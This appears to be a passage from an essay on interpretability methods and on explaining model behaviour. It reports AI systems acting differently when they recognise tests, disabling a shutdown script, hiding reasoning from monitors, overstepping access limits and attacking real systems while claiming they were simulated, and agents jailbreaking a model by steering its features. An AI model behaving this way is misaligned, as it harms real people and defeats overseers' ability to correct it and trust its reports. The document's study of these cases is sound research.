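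Readouts are a sensible first step for explaining a single puzzling output. They can show which part of a long transcript to examine, and they may suggest an explanation nobody had thought of. A graph is worth the extra work when the explanation includes a claim about steps, as in "Texas led to Austin". A readout may also help fill gaps in a graph. If error nodes block a trace, an NLA can still describe the state at that point, because it doesn't depend on a dictionary of features.

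### Where the effort should go

Researchers disagree about how much effort to put into finding full mechanisms. In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. The team would instead pick problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on proxy tasks, which are concrete tasks on current models that stand in for those problems.

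Nanda's team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, but learned little from better reconstruction scores about whether the autoencoders were useful. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that they were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but did worse than simpler methods when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for.

His main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, partly because it had become better at recognising them. Anthropic researchers measured how the model's activity on prompts about being tested differed from its activity on ordinary prompts. When they subtracted this difference while the model ran, misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent. They did not need to know the detailed mechanism to do this.

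Some explanations don't require looking inside the model. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, Nanda's team read its written reasoning and found that the model seemed confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. They added a sentence saying that the shutdown took priority, and the model then always complied. The explanation was good enough to fix the behaviour, and adding the sentence also tested the explanation, because the model could have kept disabling the script.

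That approach depends on models writing down the reasoning that matters, and newer models do this less reliably. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Lindsey gives this as one reason for a change of priorities at Anthropic, announced on 3 December 2026. The interpretability team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts. It now puts more effort into work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring internal activity and investigating why a model misbehaved. Lindsey knows well what attribution graphs can do, having led the 2025 study that traced the Dallas prompt.

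A commenter on the DeepMind post defends the search for full mechanisms, arguing that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work and that asking for a practical goal steers people away from such discoveries. Nanda and his colleagues partly agree and want some of the field to keep doing open-ended research, but they think curiosity already attracts more researchers to it than its value justifies.

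*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that judging interpretability against methods that ignore a model's internals selects for winning the comparison rather than for understanding. It also says that NLAs fail because nobody can trace which part of a state produced a description, and because the description may be invented. The objection about tracing is fair, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge it. But the Russian case shows that an NLA can still be useful when its descriptions can be checked against independent evidence.

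Another reason to study mechanisms is that a model may be unable to put some of its internal information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model that might not be able to describe a hidden trigger for its bad behaviour, even though other methods could detect it. An NLA might miss the trigger for the same reason, and readers couldn't tell from its fluent description that anything had been left out.

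The most ambitious argument is that full understanding could provide guarantees. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* gives the example of knowing for certain that an AI is reporting its beliefs honestly, and expresses doubt that pragmatic work could ever offer a similar guarantee. Cammarata's case for readable neurons makes full understanding look more achievable than it did a few years ago. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* credits the pragmatic side with testing its ideas against real behaviour but argues that both sides miss something.

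The case for guarantees is about what interpretability might become, and current graphs are far from that. To guarantee honesty, researchers would have to rule out every route by which a model could produce a dishonest answer, which they can't yet do for "Austin". These routes include ones through error nodes, changes in attention and features too weak to survive pruning.

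## Writing up the explanation so that a reader can check it

A researcher who has traced, labelled and tested a graph knows far more about it than any reader will, so the write-up must include enough of that knowledge for a reader to find a mistake. It can be a schematic of supernodes, an interactive graph, a written account or a system that answers questions, and each form leaves out something different.

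### Schematics and interactive graphs

A schematic is the clearest way to present the claim. The one for the Dallas prompt needs only a few boxes and arrows, and a reader can restate it in a sentence. But a box looks the same whether it stands for one feature or 90, and an arrow looks the same whether the edges it combines all have the same sign or nearly cancel out. A schematic also has no natural place to show what the explanation leaves out. For example, the hand-made Dallas diagram for Gemma-2-2B has a replacement score of 0.30, but a reader can't tell this from its boxes.

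The diagram would be easier to check if each box showed its number of features and each arrow showed its positive and negative totals separately. In the earlier invented example, the arrow from Dallas to Texas would be labeled "+3.0, −0.8" instead of 2.2. A grey box for error nodes would show how much of the output the features leave unexplained.

Ameisen and colleagues published their graphs in an interactive viewer. The tokens of the prompt run from left to right, the layers run upwards, and the candidate outputs are at the top. Clicking on a node shows its strongest incoming and outgoing edges and the text examples for its feature. Readers can also pin nodes to a smaller diagram and group them. Anyone who doubts a group's label, such as "Texas", can look at the texts that activate its features.

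Haiku's weights are not public, though, so readers of its graphs can inspect the edges but can't run a new test. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes circuit tracing tools for open models, hosted on Neuronpedia. A reader can enter a prompt there, generate its graph, annotate and share it, and change feature values to see how the output changes. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* points out that the site can also display supernodes from an automatic method. To check the Dallas explanation, a reader could replace "Dallas" with "Houston", see whether the same Texas features are active, and turn them down to see whether the output changes.

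An interactive graph makes it hard to see how the author got from hundreds of nodes to the explanation. The labels all look alike, whether the author tested them or guessed. Readers who explore freely may also find support for whatever they already believe. It helps to start from the author's pinned nodes, then look at the most influential unpinned ones. Before publishing, an author can also give a colleague the graph without labels or groups, ask for an explanation, and compare it with their own.

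### Written accounts

Text can explain why a test matters and how sure the author is, which is hard to do in a diagram. But ordinary verbs don't show the size of an effect or the kind of evidence for it. "Texas led to 'Austin'" could describe a contribution of 6 logits or 0.1 logits, and the evidence could be an edge in a graph or an intervention. A careful author might use "contributed" only for edges and "changed" only for the results of interventions.

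Mahale (2026), in *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations*, generated written explanations automatically for the recipient task in GPT-2 Small. Mahale wrote 50 prompts, made a second version of each with the names swapped, and used activation patching to measure how much of the right name's original lead each attention head restored:

recovery = (patched lead − swapped lead) / (original lead − swapped lead)

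The average lead was 3.36 on the original prompts and −3.53 on the swapped ones, a gap of 6.89. Patching the strongest head recovered 17.4 percent of that gap, equivalent to raising the lead by 1.20, from −3.53 to −2.33. The recoveries for the top six heads added up to 61.4 percent.

Mahale turned these results into text in two ways. The first was to fill in a fixed template with the prediction and the names of the heads. The second was to give a language model the heads, their attention percentages and the explained model's confidence, and have it write a sentence or two. In one example, it wrote that head 9 in layer 9 gave "Mary" 66.5 percent of its attention and "John" 7.0 percent.

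The language model's explanations scored 99 percent for quality and the templates 60 percent. But the score only measures whether the text mentions five things: specific heads, attention percentages, the predicted name, the recipient's name and the other person's name. GPT-2 answered all 50 prompts correctly, so the predicted name was always the recipient's name, and mentioning it earned two points. The templates lost points because they contained no percentages and never named the other person. An explanation that swapped the two percentages would apparently still get full marks.

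Separate scores measure whether the cited heads mattered. Sufficiency is the share of the right name's lead that the heads account for, and comprehensiveness is the share that disappears when those heads are removed. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two scores.

| Heads cited | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six chosen by patching | 100.0% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
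| Chosen by attention | 16.7% | 26.6% | 20.6% |
| Six chosen at random | 46.7% | 28.8% | 35.6% |

Mahale emphasises the 75 percent improvement over choosing heads by attention. But random heads have almost the same combined score as the heads Mahale chose, and removing them hurt the prediction slightly more. The paper also doesn't explain how heads that account for 61.4 percent of the effect can have a sufficiency of 100 percent.

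The explanations also use the same six heads for every prompt, although each explanation is about a single prompt. A head outside those six was among the top contributors in 82 percent of the cases where the explanation failed, but no explanation could include it. The model's confidence in its answer had almost no correlation with comprehensiveness (0.009), so a reader can't use confidence to tell which explanations to trust.

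### Systems that answer questions

A reader with only one question may not want to search a graph or read a full account. In *Circuit Oracle*, Tan, Kabir and colleagues (2026) built a system of language-model agents that answer questions about a model by following the edges of its attribution graph. For the Dallas prompt, a reader might ask whether the model used Texas. An agent could start at "Austin", look up its strongest inputs, read their descriptions and follow them back towards "Dallas".

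The agents need no extra training. For each kind of question, the researchers write a "skill", which is a set of instructions in ordinary language with suitable tools, such as one for steering features. They tried the system on three tasks:

- **Spurious features.** A probe can give the right answers for a bad reason. For example, a probe for rude comments might respond to capital letters (an invented case). The agents had to detect such features in a probe's circuit.
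- **Hidden knowledge.** The target was a "taboo" model, trained to keep a word secret, and the agents had to find out what the model was hiding.
- **Jailbreaking.** The agents had to find changes to internal features that would make a model comply with requests it normally refuses.

On all three tasks, the system matched or beat task-specific methods that didn't use the graph. These are good tests because the answers can be checked. For example, a guess at the secret word is right or wrong regardless of how convincing the agent's explanation is.

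A right answer still doesn't show that the agents followed the right path. They might guess a secret word from a few suggestive feature descriptions, much as Claude Code guessed what some small models did without loading them. Beating a method that has no graph is also weak evidence that the graph helped, since capable agents with steering tools might do well without a graph. Giving the same agents the same tools and a graph with shuffled edges would be a more informative comparison.

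The main danger is that readers learn only about what they ask. For example, the answer to "Did the model use Texas?" could be a truthful "yes" that leaves out the direct route from Dallas to Austin. A better question is "What contributed to 'Austin', and how much of the influence is untraced?" The answer should list the nodes the agents visited, the edges between them and any interventions they ran, so that the reader can retrace the path in an interactive graph.

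### Testing explanations on people

Most of the scores for labels, groups and written accounts come from automatic tests. Patel et al. and *ADAG* compared automatic descriptions or groups with ones made by people, but automatic methods scored both. Mahale lists having no human evaluation as a limitation. None of these scores measures whether an explanation helps a person predict what the model will do or notice when it is wrong.

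Language models can't replace human readers here. A judge model can read 500 feature descriptions without tiring, so it is a poor guide to whether a busy reader would finish them. It also can't show how confident a person becomes after reading an explanation, which matters because a fluent explanation could easily make readers more confident without making them more accurate.

A useful study would ask questions that readers can't answer from general knowledge. Most people could guess that the model will say "Sacramento" when "Oakland" replaces "Dallas", so that question tests their geography. It would be better to ask what Haiku does when researchers suppress the "say a capital" features. (It stops naming capitals.)

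One group of readers would see the real explanation, another a plausible false one, and a third only the prompt and the answer. If the false explanation helped as much as the real one, readers would not be benefiting from the real one being true. If the real explanation raised readers' accuracy from 60 to 75 percent and each reader answered one question, the test would need about 150 readers per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance threshold. Ten colleagues can still point out a confusing diagram, but they are too few to show that the explanation helps.

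Researchers could test whether readers can find errors by putting a misleading label, such as *ADAG*'s "Sacramento S-capitals", in the Dallas diagram and measuring how many readers notice it and how long they take.

### Explaining an incident to the public

Companies sometimes have to explain a model's actions to people who can't examine the model. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them with it. Anthropic's first explanation was that the models seemed to believe the real systems were simulated, because they kept writing that the systems were.

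In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said, and concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task. The strongest evidence comes from Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed other copies of the model each tool result from the incident separately, and they judged 79 percent to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning clearly identified the results as real for only about 1 percent of its actions. The comparison is uneven because the copies were asked directly. But the model's reasoning described the results as simulated for 72 percent of actions, so its not mentioning the question doesn't fully explain the gap.

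The researchers also edited the transcript at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to a harmful plan, then ran the model again from there. If its belief that it was in a simulation explained the action, evidence against that belief should have made the action rarer. Adding signs that the target was real raised the share of reruns in which the model noted that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but it went ahead about 45 percent of the time either way. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from carrying out the original plan. The July explanation therefore wasn't entirely wrong, but belief in a simulation explains much less than Anthropic first thought.

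A single transcript can also be misleading. In one, an internal research model stopped its attack just after recognising the name of a real company, which suggests that recognising the name made it stop. But when Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. With a fictional company name, it never stopped. Recognising the company probably contributed to the decision but was seldom enough on its own.

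The evidence from inside Mythos 5 is weaker. For 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated, natural language autoencoders produced descriptions suggesting that it was real. Anthropic also used a template lens, which measures how closely an internal state resembles the average state before a given word. States resembling those before words such as "probably" appeared at 11.6 percent of positions when the model called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2 percent in a matched control. Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own. Some autoencoder descriptions portrayed the model as building a justification for continuing, but they may only reflect the text, since the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated.

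Because Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, outsiders without access to the model can check the quotations and the order of events, count how often the environment is called simulated in the reasoning, and have a different model judge the tool results. They can't repeat the reruns or read the internal states. Anthropic relied heavily on automatic graders and could not check all their decisions by hand, so it would be worth publishing every edited transcript and rerun, along with the graders' instructions. Outsiders could then at least check how Anthropic classified the results.

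Outsiders also can't confirm that there were no other incidents. Anthropic missed one in its first search and found it in August, after assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an investigation of at least eight weeks. This kind of access is the closest thing to a public check on claims that depend on private data.

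A separate incident occurred in July during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which disclosed it in its *Incident Report*. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and these actions affected real people and organisations. AISI and Anthropic investigated independently and published their results on the same day in October.

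Working for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues built simulated versions of the original test (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

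Two independent investigations are much better than one, although AISI ran the tests in which the incident happened and so has its own interest in how people explain it. A simulated replication also has a weakness, because a model that calls it a simulation is right. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even then, which seems sensible given that the model's stated belief was such a poor guide to its actions. If other researchers can obtain the simulated tests, the results for other companies' models will be the easiest to check, because checking them doesn't require access to Mythos 5.

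### A reporting template

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) propose a ten-item reporting checklist for methods that score a model's inputs. They argue that such scores mean little unless the author reports the assumptions behind them, such as the baseline. They cite a study of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Mechanistic explanations depend on more choices, including the features, the pruning threshold and the strength of each intervention.

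Here is a template for reporting them, filled in for the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B. The entries combine published results from different studies with invented ones. In a real report, all the entries would come from the same graph and set of tests.

| Item | Entry | Source of the values |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Texas features combine with "capital" features to raise "Austin" on this prompt | – |
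| Target and contrasts | "Austin" (probability 44%), compared with "Sacramento" and with "Houston" | Probability from Hanna and colleagues, for a close variant of the prompt |
| Method and versions | Attribution graph with cross-layer transcoder features, attention frozen; circuit-tracer, commit 4f2a9c1 | Commit invented |
| Size and influence kept | About 20 features in five groups; completeness 0.70, replacement 0.30 | Birardi and Paulo |
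| Labels, with detection accuracy on similar texts | "Texas" 85%, "capital" 90%, "say Austin" 65% | Invented |
| Predictions made beforehand | With Texas features at 0 and California features at their Oakland values, "Austin" falls by 3 to 5 logits and "Sacramento" comes first. Asked for the largest city, the model says "Los Angeles" | Invented |
| Results | "Austin" fell by 3.4, but "Sacramento" came second. "Los Angeles" came first on the largest-city question | Invented |
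| Failed tests | "Sacramento" came first only when the California features were at twice their Oakland values | Invented |
| | Swapping Texas in for another state failed for 11 of 49 states | Birardi and Paulo |
| Controls | Swaps with shuffled group labels worked for 0 of 49 states | Birardi and Paulo |
| | 3 of 200 matched random groups lowered "Austin" as far (p ≈ 0.02) | Invented |
| Missing parts | 70% of the influence on the output is outside the diagram. The direct route from Dallas and the reasons for the attention patterns were not examined | Share from Birardi and Paulo, the rest invented |
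| Links | Saved graph, code for every test, all results including failures | Placeholders |

The target needs two contrasts because "Sacramento" tests the part of the claim about the state and "Houston" tests the part about the capital.

The author should revise the claim to reflect the failed test. At natural values, the California features didn't put "Sacramento" first, so the author can say that the Texas features contributed to "Austin" but not that the state alone decides the answer. The label "say Austin" had an accuracy of 65 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing, so the author should replace it with the narrower "raises 'Austin' on this prompt."

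The predictions need a date that readers can verify, for example from a file in a public code repository. The list of failures should cover every strength and every range of layers the author tried.

With an open model such as Gemma, a reader can rerun everything from the links. With a closed model such as Haiku, the author can publish the full graph's activations and edges so that readers can recompute the scores, prune the graph differently and look for a second route. Readers can't repeat the interventions, so the author should state whether anyone outside the company has repeated them.
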